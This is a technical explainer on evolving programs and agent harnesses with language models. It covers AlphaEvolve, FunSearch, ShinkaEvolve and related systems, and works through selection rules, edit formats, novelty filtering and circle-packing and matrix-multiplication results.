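# Evolving code and AI agents with language models, and what it means for AI-driven AI research

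## Background: evolving programs with language models

Evolutionary program search with language models produces software by repeated trial and selection. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, receives a program and writes a changed version. An automatic test runs and scores that version, and the programs that score well become the starting points for further changes. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to find new mathematical constructions, speed up code in large computing systems, and redesign the software through which language models carry out tasks on their own. The method combines genetic programming, which has evolved programs through random variation since the 1980s, with earlier work that trained neural networks on large collections of human-written code.

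### A sorting routine as an example

Suppose we want a fast way to sort lists of numbers. The starting *program* is bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The *evaluator*, an automatic test, runs the program on a few hundred lists, checks that each comes out sorted, and measures the time. It then computes a single number, the program's *fitness*, which could be zero if any list comes out wrong and otherwise the number of lists sorted per second.

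Each round of the search starts from a *parent*, a program taken from the *archive*, the stored set of scored programs. *Selection* is the rule for choosing parents. It favours high fitness but usually gives weaker programs some chance, since a slow routine may contain an idea that leads to a better program after a few more changes. *Mutation* changes the parent, for instance by making a bubble sort stop after a sweep with no swaps. *Crossover* combines two parents. If the archive holds merge sort (fast on long lists) and insertion sort (fast on short ones), a crossover could split long lists as merge sort does and sort the short pieces with insertion sort. The new program is a *proposal*. The evaluator scores it, and it joins the archive if it is good enough.

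None of this depends on how the mutation step works. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system to mathematics, describes the system as having the same two parts, a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that acts as the fitness function. The generator differs from those in the older tradition.

### Classical genetic programming and its limits

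Classical genetic programming makes its changes at random. It usually stores a program as a tree, in which each inner node is an operation and the branches below it are the operands. Mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one, while crossover swaps branches between two trees. Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950, and John Koza developed the idea into a field in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By 2010 Koza could list 77 results competitive with human work.

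The method never became an ordinary way to write software. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Evolution through Large Models*. First, a researcher often has to choose in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution may use, which limits what can evolve. Second, few changes to a program have small effects, whereas slightly changing a neural network's weights only slightly changes its behaviour. Changing a single symbol in a program can change everything it does. For example, replacing "greater than" with "less than" in the sorting routine makes it sort backwards.

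Random edits do not always break code. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) measured 22 programs, 14 of them production software, and found that over 30% of random mutations left the test results unchanged. But these edits do not necessarily improve the program, and many improvements need several changes at once. For example, stopping bubble sort early requires a variable that records whether a swap has happened, a line that sets it, a line that resets it before each sweep, and a condition that checks it. Without the condition, the other three parts only make the routine slower, so selection does not favor them. If a random edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of supplying each part independently, all four would arrive together about once in 10¹² attempts.

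### A language model as the mutation operator

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it draws one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Because each token is drawn this way, the same prompt (the text the model receives) can yield many different continuations, which is useful in a mutation operator. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts its training text well. When that text contains a lot of human code, likely continuations tend to be code that a programmer might have written.

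*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) explains why language models have an advantage over random edits. The model has learned common patterns and routines, and it can also use information in the prompt, such as a comment stating a function's purpose. Researchers no longer have to design a set of allowed mutations for every new problem. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) formally describes the resulting algorithm, in which the operators of genetic programming keep their roles but each works by prompting a model.

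Lehman and colleagues tested this advantage directly. They took a correct function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and introduced up to five bugs. Four were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a 3 in place of the 2. Each mutation operator then had one step to repair all the bugs. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, tiny by present standards, could still repair all five. Its success rate dropped mainly when the fifth bug was added, which was a wrong number rather than a wrong variable name.

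The comparison slightly favored the model, because its prompt included the message "Fixed bugs" and a description of the function, neither of which random mutation can use. But the ability to use such hints is a large part of what makes the model useful. In a companion test on a quadratic formula with plus signs changed to minus signs, the description did not determine which signs were correct, and the model still did much better than random mutation.

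Tests on real software have had more mixed results. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) edited JCodec, a Java video library, using both random operators and GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Among random edits, 91 of the 967 that copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements compiled and passed all unit tests, as did 166 of the 860 that inserted a break, continue or return statement. Of the model's edits, 292 of 645 passed, more than twice the better random rate. But many of these were duplicates, and the model had only 154 distinct passing edits, compared with 161 for random insertion. When the team searched for faster code, the model's edits produced more improvements, but random statement edits produced the largest one, saving 508 milliseconds compared with 395 for the model's best. The prompt also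 mattered a great deal. When it requested code without giving any context, none of the model's 1,000 suggestions could be parsed.

The repetition persists in newer models. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) removed selection and had models, chiefly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid, and the study reduced each one to a skeleton that keeps the control flow and ignores details such as "left" or "right". In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations produced a skeleton that had already appeared. Chains often alternated between a few forms. Random subtree mutation did not show comparable convergence, so the small language cannot fully explain the repetition. The models' tendency to write familiar code makes their edits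 plausible, but it also seems to narrow them. The experiment deliberately left out selection and an archive, which work against this narrowing in a working search.

### From genetic programming to agents that edit themselves

Genetic programming evolves programs through a loop of variation, scoring and selection. Evolution through Large Models, published in 2022 by a team mostly from OpenAI, kept this loop but replaced random mutation with a language model. Its main experiment evolved Python programs that build Sodarace robots, which are two-dimensional walkers made of point masses and oscillating springs. A robot's fitness was the distance it covered in a simulator within a fixed time. The language model was a *diff model*, trained on code changes from GitHub to predict each edit from the original file and the programmer's short note about the change. To mutate a program, the search gave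 the model the program and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function."

The archive in that experiment used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that guards against the narrowing Gurkan and colleagues later measured. It divides robots into a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 cells by height, width and mass, and keeps only the best robot in each cell. A new robot enters if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. A squat, slow walker therefore stays in the archive even if taller ones are faster, as long as no walker of the same build is faster. Runs of about a million evaluations, each started from one mediocre hand-written program, filled most of the 1,728 cells with a kind of walker that was absent from the model's original training data.

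Lehman and colleagues then used the evolved robots to train another model to design a walker for a given terrain. Some of the starting programs that led to high fitness scores on flat ground gave poor results on new terrain, apparently because their walkers moved chaotically and depended on precise initial conditions.

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the loop to open research problems. Their system, FunSearch, found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had previously found.

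A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a system built around one or more models that plans, uses tools and works through a task in several steps. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses roughly this definition but notes that the field has not agreed on one. The *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the code that provides the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around the model. In a simple coding agent, the harness passes the task to the model, runs the command that the model writes in reply, returns the output, and repeats until the work is done. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In SWE-bench, for example, each task is to make a described change in an existing code repository.

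A harness is a program that a benchmark can score, so the same search applies. In 2024, Hu and colleagues built a system in which a *meta agent*, an agent that designs other agents, writes new harnesses in Python and tests them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends FunSearch from single functions of up to 20 lines to entire files of several hundred. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, describes a coding agent that edits its own harness, with no separate designer. In September 2025, the company Sakana AI followed with ShinkaEvolve, an openly released system that made the search more efficient. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a record on a circle-packing problem after about 150 proposals, where earlier systems typically needed thousands.

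The agent branch has since grown quickly. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey with the same main title as the paper by Hu and colleagues, sorts thirty-three methods published between 2022 and mid-2026 by what they optimise, from a single prompt to an agent's full code.

### What a search can change

All these systems edit text and keep the versions that score well. They differ in what text they edit, and that determines whether an improvement can feed back into the search.

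Often the text is a *solution* to some task, such as a sorting routine or a method for packing circles. Finding a better solution does not usually improve the system doing the search. A faster sorting routine, for example, does not improve the model that proposed it. Some solutions can help indirectly. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found code that sped up the training of the model it runs on, but a speedup like this benefits the search only through a later model.

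A search can also edit the *harness of another agent*, so that the product is itself an AI system. This system may solve mathematics or coding problems better than any hand-built version, but its designer does not improve along with it. In the system of Hu and colleagues, the meta agent stays the same throughout, however good the agents it designs become.

A *self-modifying agent* edits its own code, and the edited agent makes the next edit. Of these systems, it comes closest to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Whether it achieves this depends on an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state, that a higher score on coding benchmarks means greater skill at rewriting oneself. Even in their system, the agent cannot edit the outer procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

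These categories distinguish uses of a system more than they distinguish systems. For example, Lange and colleagues used the same software to evolve both circle packings and harnesses for competition mathematics.

In most of this work, the language model's weights stay fixed. What the search learns is stored in the archive and the evolved code, so later edits come from the same model with a better prompt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats updates to the weights and updates to the harness as separate routes to self-improvement. Harness changes are typically faster and easier to undo, while weight changes are slower but consolidate a gain across many tasks. Lehman and colleagues once retrained their diff model on edits that earlier runs had accepted, and later runs improved greatly. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that also rewrite their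 own training scripts, but left this to future work because training a large model takes so much computation.

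## How the search loop works

One geometry problem illustrates each step of the cycle that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run. The task is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square with sides of length 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known sum was 2.634, and later packings reach about 2.636.

### What the program outputs and how the evaluator checks it

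A packing program returns 26 triples (x, y, r), each giving a circle's centre and radius. The evaluator first counts them. It then checks that every circle lies inside the square, which means that x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Finally it goes through all 325 pairs of circles and checks that

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ.

If every check passes, the fitness is the sum of the radii. Otherwise it is zero. Computers round decimals, so circles that exactly touch may seem to overlap slightly, and the evaluator needs some tolerance. The tolerance has to be tiny, because allowing overlaps of 0.00001 would let every radius grow by half that amount and the sum by 0.00013, which is more than the gap between AlphaEvolve's packing and the ones that later beat it.

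The user writes this evaluator and a starting program. In AlphaEvolve, special comment lines mark the blocks of code that the model may edit, and the rest of the file stays fixed. A file can contain several such blocks, in any programming language, whereas FunSearch worked only in Python. The starting code must run, but it can be crude. For the circles, it could lay out a 6 × 6 grid and keep the first 26 places:

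```python
def pack():                       # the editable block
    k = 6                         # circles per row
    r = 1 / (2 * k)
    grid = [(r + 2*r*i, r + 2*r*j, r)
            for i in range(k) for j in range(k)]
    return grid[:26]
```

Each radius is 1/12, so the program scores 26/12, or about 2.167.

### One full cycle

In outline, the loop that Novikov and colleagues describe looks like this:

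```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = archive.sample()
    prompt = build_prompt(task, parent, examples)
    edit   = model.generate(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluate_in_stages(child)
    archive.add(child, scores)
```

Besides the parent, the archive supplies a few other programs as examples. AlphaEvolve's archive is a mixture of MAP-Elites and separately evolving populations.

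The prompt contains the parent, the examples, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. FunSearch showed the model little beyond earlier programs. AlphaEvolve's users can add equations, explanations or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the software picks from these at random to vary the prompts. The model can also write instructions for its own later prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. In tests on matrix multiplication, the results got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the added context or the evolving instructions.

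A model then writes the edit. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The earlier FunSearch used small models trained only on code and did not benefit from larger ones. It needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

Running the child program can take far more computing than writing it. AlphaEvolve can evaluate programs in stages, with a small test to catch broken ones and harder tests for those that do well. This helps when a program has to train a neural network or run a long search, but it would save nothing when checking a finished packing, which takes a fraction of a second. FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single proposal. It spreads that work over many machines because, if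 each score took days, the search could not build many edits on top of one another.

The archive stores the program with its scores and output. An evaluator may return several scores, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one. They guess that programs that excel on different measures have different structures, so the model sees more varied examples. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that gives a crashed program a fitness of zero but keeps the error log for use in future prompts.

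### Three ways to edit a program

A *diff* changes only part of the code. The model quotes a segment of the parent and writes its replacement, and the software swaps one for the other. An edit to the grid program might contain two swaps:

```
search:   k = 6
replace:  k = 5

search:   return grid[:26]
replace:  return grid + [(0.2, 0.2, 0.0414)]
```

The new grid has 25 larger circles of radius 0.1, and the 26th sits in the gap between four of them. The score rises from 2.167 to 2.5414. A diff saves output in a long file because the model writes only the lines that change. But the quoted segment must match the parent exactly, and the swaps must work together. With the first swap alone, the program would return 25 circles and score zero. To prevent this kind of mistake, AlphaEvolve's prompt instructs the model to define any new variable it refers to.

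In a *full rewrite*, the model writes out the entire block again. Longer code means more text to generate, and each rewrite may break lines that already worked. AlphaEvolve offers this option for very short code and for changes too large for a diff. The circle program now needs such a large change. With these 26 centres, no choice of radii gives a sum above 2.5414, so the circles have to move. A rewrite could replace the grid with a search routine that shifts the centres slightly, works out the best radii for the new positions, and keeps the shift if the sum has grown. For fixed centres every constraint is linear, so a standard solver can find the best radii exactly.

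Classical genetic programming does *crossover* by splicing code from different programs, which often breaks both the syntax and the meaning, as Assumpção and colleagues point out. CodeEvolve instead shows the model a few other programs beside the parent, so that it can use their ideas when it edits the parent. For example, one packing program might find good rough layouts while another is better at the final adjustments. Every added program makes the prompt longer and more expensive, and the model may still combine parts that rest on incompatible assumptions. But in a test with 32 circles, searches that showed the model two or three extra programs beat AlphaEvolve's result, while searches that showed it only the parent's ancestors did not.

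### From 2.54 to 2.636

The rewritten circle program searches for a packing instead of describing one directly, and Novikov and colleagues consider this shift the main reason for their mathematical results. For many problems, AlphaEvolve gave each evolved program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and scored it on how much it could improve that construction. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. The final construction often came from a series of programs, none of which would have found it alone. Novikov and colleagues suspect that for highly symmetric problems, a short program that builds the answer directly works better.

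The radii in AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles sum to 2.63586. CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It passed AlphaEvolve's score after roughly 900 model calls, which cost about $6. With Gemini 2.5 models it needed only about 400 calls, but they cost nearly $35. Gains at these high scores are very small. AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by about 0.002 and CodeEvolve added another 0.0001, whereas the diff above added 0.37.

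### AlphaEvolve's mathematical results

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested many of them and advised on how to set them up. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The table gives some of the improvements, with later results from CodeEvolve and other systems.

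| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices (fewer is better) | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Sum of radii, 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| Sum of radii, 32 circles (higher is better) | 2.936 | 2.93794 | 2.93956 |
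| 16 points in a plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound on a constant (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50313 |

The matrix result drew the most attention. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications to find the product of two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so a small saving compounds for large ones. With 49 multiplications per step, the work for an n × n matrix grows as n to the power 2.807, and with 48 the exponent falls to 2.792. Some older methods need fewer than 49 multiplications for a single 4 × 4 product, but they cannot be nested like this. An earlier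 DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found a nestable method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1.

The 48 products came from a numerical search program that AlphaEvolve evolved. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that adjusts the coefficients of a candidate method until its output matches the true matrix product. The fitness combined the lowest number of multiplications found with the share of random starts that reached it, so a program could score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it broke a record. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve added features such as random noise to help the program explore and a penalty that pulled coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to such numbers, which made the final check exact. Of the 54 matrix sizes tried, AlphaEvolve beat the record for 14, matched it for 38 and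 fell short for 2.

Nobody seems to have found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications, but others have improved the method. AlphaEvolve's version needs complex numbers. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published one that also uses 48 multiplications but only rational coefficients. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 additions, subtractions and scalings, which works in any number system that allows halving. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

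The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve proved that it is at least 593 in 11 dimensions by finding 593 points with whole-number coordinates, all farther from one another than any of them is from the origin. Spheres touching the central one in those 593 directions cannot overlap, and because the coordinates are whole numbers, the distances can be compared without rounding error. By May 2026, AI agents on a shared platform for open problems had raised the bound to 604. They reached it through a series of submissions and public discussion with one another, rather than in a single run.

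### Sampling, reinforcement learning and test-time training

The archive distinguishes this loop from *independent sampling*, which prompts the model many times for a new program and keeps the best one. With independent sampling, every attempt at the circle problem would start from the same task description or the same 6 × 6 grid. If one attempt found the layout that scores 2.5414, the next could not build on it. The advantage of independent sampling is that all the attempts can run at once.

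*Reinforcement learning* also learns from scored attempts, but it adjusts the weights of a neural network. It usually produces a *policy*, a network that picks an action in each situation, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's produces code. Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for finding a rule to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, partly because engineers could read and debug the resulting formula.

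*Test-time training* combines the two. The search still evolves programs, but it also updates the model's weights while it works on the problem, so the mutation operator itself changes. TTT-Discover, ThetaEvolve and GAE all do this. In GAE, described by Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, the model writes eight children of the same parent and the evaluator scores each one. Each child's *advantage* is then

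Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where Rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update makes edits with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight score the same, the group contains no information about which edit was better, and GAE skips the update. GAE also subtracts the parent's score from every child's, although this cancels out in the formula because all eight share a parent. A second, smaller network learns which type of edit to request. On the task of finding equations for oscillating systems, Chen and Cheng report that GAE matched or beat searches with fixed weights.

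Updating the weights requires access to them and hardware to train on, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The benefit seems to depend on the problem. In the comparison by Assumpção and colleagues, ThetaEvolve scored 2.63598 on the 26 circles with an 8-billion-parameter model, but CodeEvolve matched it with a larger model whose weights never changed. ThetaEvolve did better on the first autocorrelation inequality, where researchers bound a constant by constructing step functions. It reached 1.50313, compared with 1.51343 for CodeEvolve's better configuration. The two systems differ in more than weight updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this gap comes from training.

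### From one model call to an agent that experiments

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model writes each edit in a single reply. Unlike a human programmer, it cannot try out code before submitting it, so its only information about how a program behaves comes from the evaluator.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single call with an agent that keeps one conversation throughout the search. The agent can edit the current program, write and run its own test scripts, and look up any archived program. It chooses when to submit a version to the evaluator, but can run at most ten experiments first. It cannot see the evaluator's test cases. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises what it has tried and continues from the summary.

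One task was to pack items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. In one run, the agent generated 400 test sequences and measured where this rule wasted space. The smallest item had size 20, so nothing could fill a gap below 20, and such gaps made up 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. Its new rule puts an item of size s in the bin with the largest U(L) − U(L − s), which is the bin where the item most reduces the expected waste. On the hidden test cases, Best Fit used 6.55% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the agent's first submission, which used the new rule, reduced this to 5.39%.

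To measure what the experiments contribute, Peng and colleagues ran the same system without them. They compared both versions with OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, using three language models and five runs per combination. On bin packing, the final excess averaged 3.4% to 4.5% with experiments, 5.5% to 6.3% without them, and 5.5% to 6.1% for OpenEvolve. The version without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either bin packing or a factory scheduling task. A long conversation with a memory of earlier attempts therefore seems to add little by itself, though five runs could be too few to detect a modest effect. On twelve equation-discovery problems, with one run each, the full system recovered eleven equations, compared with six for the version without experiments.

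The full AgenticEvolve system usually needed fewer than 20 submissions to match OpenEvolve's result from a 180-step run. That count leaves out the agent's own experiments, which also run programs and use model calls. At equal spending on the models, AgenticEvolve did better than OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but about equally well with a GLM model. The benefit of fewer submissions is therefore clearest when the official evaluation takes most of the compute, as with a long training run, and the agent can learn something useful from its own tests that need less.

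## Sample efficiency and novelty control

AgenticEvolve saves official evaluations by letting an agent test its ideas first. A search can also save them by choosing more carefully which program to edit, which model edits it, and which new programs to run. *Sample efficiency* is how good a result a search reaches with a given number of evaluated programs. It matters most when each evaluation requires training a neural network or running an agent on a benchmark.

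Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need few evaluations. The system runs much the same loop as AlphaEvolve, but Lange and colleagues add a rule for choosing parents that spreads edits across the archive, a filter that discards near-copies before the evaluator runs them, and a method for learning during the search which language model writes the most useful edits.

### Choosing a parent

The simplest rule is *hill climbing*, which always edits the best program so far. It makes quick progress at first but gets stuck if every small change makes that program worse. Choosing parents uniformly at random avoids this but uses most edits on weak programs. ShinkaEvolve offers two rules between these extremes.

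The *power-law* rule ranks the programs by fitness, starting from 1 for the best, and chooses program i with probability

pᵢ ∝ rankᵢ^(−α).

If α is 0, all programs are equally likely. As α grows, the rule approaches hill climbing.

The *weighted* rule also counts how many children each program already has:

pᵢ ∝ σ(λ(Fᵢ − median F)) / (1 + offspringᵢ).

Here Fᵢ is the program's fitness, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A program with median fitness gets 0.5, fitter ones get more, and λ sets how steeply the value rises with fitness. Dividing by 1 + offspringᵢ halves a program's weight after its first child and cuts it to a fifth of its original value after its fourth.

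The table applies both rules to three programs, with λ = 1 and α = 1.

| Fitness | Offspring | Sigmoid | Sigmoid ÷ (1 + offspring) | Probability, weighted rule | Probability, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.146 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The weighted rule chooses the best program least often, because the search has already edited it four times. The power law chooses it more than half the time and would keep doing so even after a hundred failed edits. The weighted rule's preference for the weakest program is temporary. Once that program has one child, its probability of being chosen falls from 0.40 to 0.25 (leaving the child out of the calculation).

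The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. With λ = 10, the published setting for circle packing, the weakest program in the table would have almost no chance of being selected, and the other two would have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. But packing scores late in a search differ by hundredths. For three programs that score 2.60, 2.62 and 2.63 and have equally many children, the probabilities are between 0.30 and 0.36. At that stage, selection depends mostly on the offspring count and mainly rotates among good programs. The power law isn't sensitive to the scale because it uses only the order of the scores.

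### Choosing a model

Language models differ in price and in the kinds of edits they tend to write, and it is hard to know in advance which will suit a problem. ShinkaEvolve treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find out which of several machines pays best without wasting too much money on the others. In the circle-packing run, it chose among five models: Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1.

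The system uses a standard method, UCB1, which picks the model with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has used that model and N is the total for all models. The second term is a bonus for models with little data. After 100 calls, a model with 50 of them gets a bonus of 0.43, while a model with only 5 gets 1.36. A model that had bad luck early on therefore gets another chance.

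The reward for an edit is

exp(max(r − baseline, 0)) − 1,

where r is the new program's fitness and the baseline is essentially the score that the edit had to beat. If the new program is worse, the reward is zero, however much worse it is. A model therefore loses nothing extra for a bold edit that crashes. The exponential also favours large gains over many small ones. Suppose one model improves its parent by 0.1 on each of ten edits, and another improves it by 1 on a single edit and fails on the other nine. Their total gains are equal, but their average rewards are 0.105 and 0.172. This suits a search for records, in which only the best program counts in the end.

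For very small gains, the exponential makes almost no difference because e^x − 1 is nearly equal to x. An improvement of 0.001 gets a reward of 0.0010005. The preference for bold models therefore depends on how the scores are scaled before they enter the formula. The formula also doesn't include price, so a model that costs ten times as much per call gets the same reward for the same gain.

### Keeping notes on earlier attempts

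The archive stores programs but not why they worked. ShinkaEvolve adds a *scratchpad*, a running document of lessons. In the circle-packing run, a small model, GPT-5-nano, updated it every ten generations by summarising the recent programs, extracting general insights and writing up to five recommendations for later prompts. A lesson might be that adjusting the radii helps only after the circles are in a good rough layout. People can read the scratchpad too, and Lange and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for further work by hand.

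Such notes can preserve lessons from failed programs that the archive no longer holds, but a wrong conclusion about one program may also steer many later edits. The published ablations, which remove or replace one mechanism at a time, do not cover the scratchpad, so its contribution is unknown. In the AgenticEvolve experiments, a long memory without the ability to run tests seemed to add little, which is some reason for caution about the scratchpad.

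### Textual, behavioural and algorithmic novelty

A program is novel if it differs from those already in the archive, but it can differ in several ways. *Textual novelty* is a difference in the code as written, *behavioural novelty* is a difference in what the program does when it runs, and *algorithmic novelty* is a difference in the method it uses. These often come apart:

| Change | Text | Behaviour | Algorithm |
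|---|---|---|---|
| Rename every variable | Different | Same | Same |
| Change `k = 6` to `k = 5` in the grid program for circles | Almost the same | Different | Same |
| Replace insertion sort with merge sort | Different | Same output, different speed | Different |

A search benefits most from algorithmic novelty, because a new method opens up further improvements, but this is also the hardest kind of novelty to measure. The text of two programs is easy to compare without running them, while comparing their behaviour requires at least a partial run, which may take as much compute as the evaluation that the search is meant to avoid.

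### Islands

One successful program can fill an archive with its descendants. To slow this down, ShinkaEvolve divides its programs among *islands*, populations that evolve separately. The search picks an island and then a parent from it. At intervals, copies of some programs may migrate to another island, so that good ideas can spread after the islands have had time to develop different ones. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use separate populations for the same reason.

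More islands allow more lines of search, but each island gets fewer edits. The circle-packing run had two islands and 150 generations, or about 75 edits per island. Its migration rate was zero, so the two populations apparently never exchanged programs. The search for mathematics harnesses used four islands and a migration rate of 0.1.

Islands preserve existing variety but can't create it. If the same models, with the same tendencies, edit both populations, both may end up with similar programs.

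### Rejecting near-copies before evaluation

*Novelty rejection sampling* checks each proposal before the evaluator runs it. An *embedding model*, here OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, converts the code into a long list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar content tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software compares the new vector u with the vector v of each stored program by computing their cosine similarity,

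cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold is 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees.

If no similarity exceeds 0.95, the proposal goes to the evaluator. If one does, a language model reads the proposal and the similar program and decides whether they differ meaningfully. If it finds no meaningful difference, the search discards the proposal and requests another.

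The filter saves the cost of evaluating near-copies, but not the cost of writing them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives $1 to $10 as the usual cost of evaluating an agent harness. Suppose that an evaluation costs $5, writing a proposal costs $0.08, and 30% of proposals are near-copies. Without a filter, each distinct program costs (0.08 + 5)/0.7, or about $7.26. With a perfect filter, it costs 0.08/0.7 + 5, or about $5.11, plus a little for the embeddings and the judge. If evaluation were free, the filter would save no money, although it would still reduce the number of programs evaluated.

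### Renamed variables and changed constants

A proposal that only renames its parent's variables is worthless, and the filter should reject it. If the two programs' embeddings have a similarity above 0.95, the judge compares the programs and can easily tell that only the names differ. But embeddings also reflect what the names mean, so changing `radius` and `centre` to `a` and `b` throughout a short program may push the similarity below the threshold, and the evaluator then runs the copy. The judge can correct the embedding model only when it wrongly flags a proposal, because proposals that pass never reach the judge. Replacing all variable names with standard placeholders before the comparison would solve this particular problem.

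Changing a single constant causes the opposite problem. In the grid program from the previous section, lowering `k` from 7 to 6 raises the score from 1.857 to 2.167, but lowering it again to 5 makes the packing invalid. The three programs differ in one character, so the similarity between their vectors would almost certainly exceed the threshold. The judge then decides whether to keep each program, and it has to predict the effect of the change without running the code. If it treats every change to a constant as trivial, it will discard the improvement from 7 to 6.

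Changes like this matter in real searches. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the constants, a median of six per program. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the run, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search. In the most extreme case, 100 iterations of evolution reached 0.521 on a point-placement problem, while tuning one intermediate program reached 0.886.

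A filter that discards changed constants can therefore throw away much of the available improvement. It could still be the right policy if a numerical optimiser tuned the constants separately, since 24 evaluations take little compute compared with a full run and don't require a language model to write each variant. The language model could then concentrate on changes of method. In the recorded runs, its most common edit was tuning constants, although changes to a program's architecture were more likely to raise the score.

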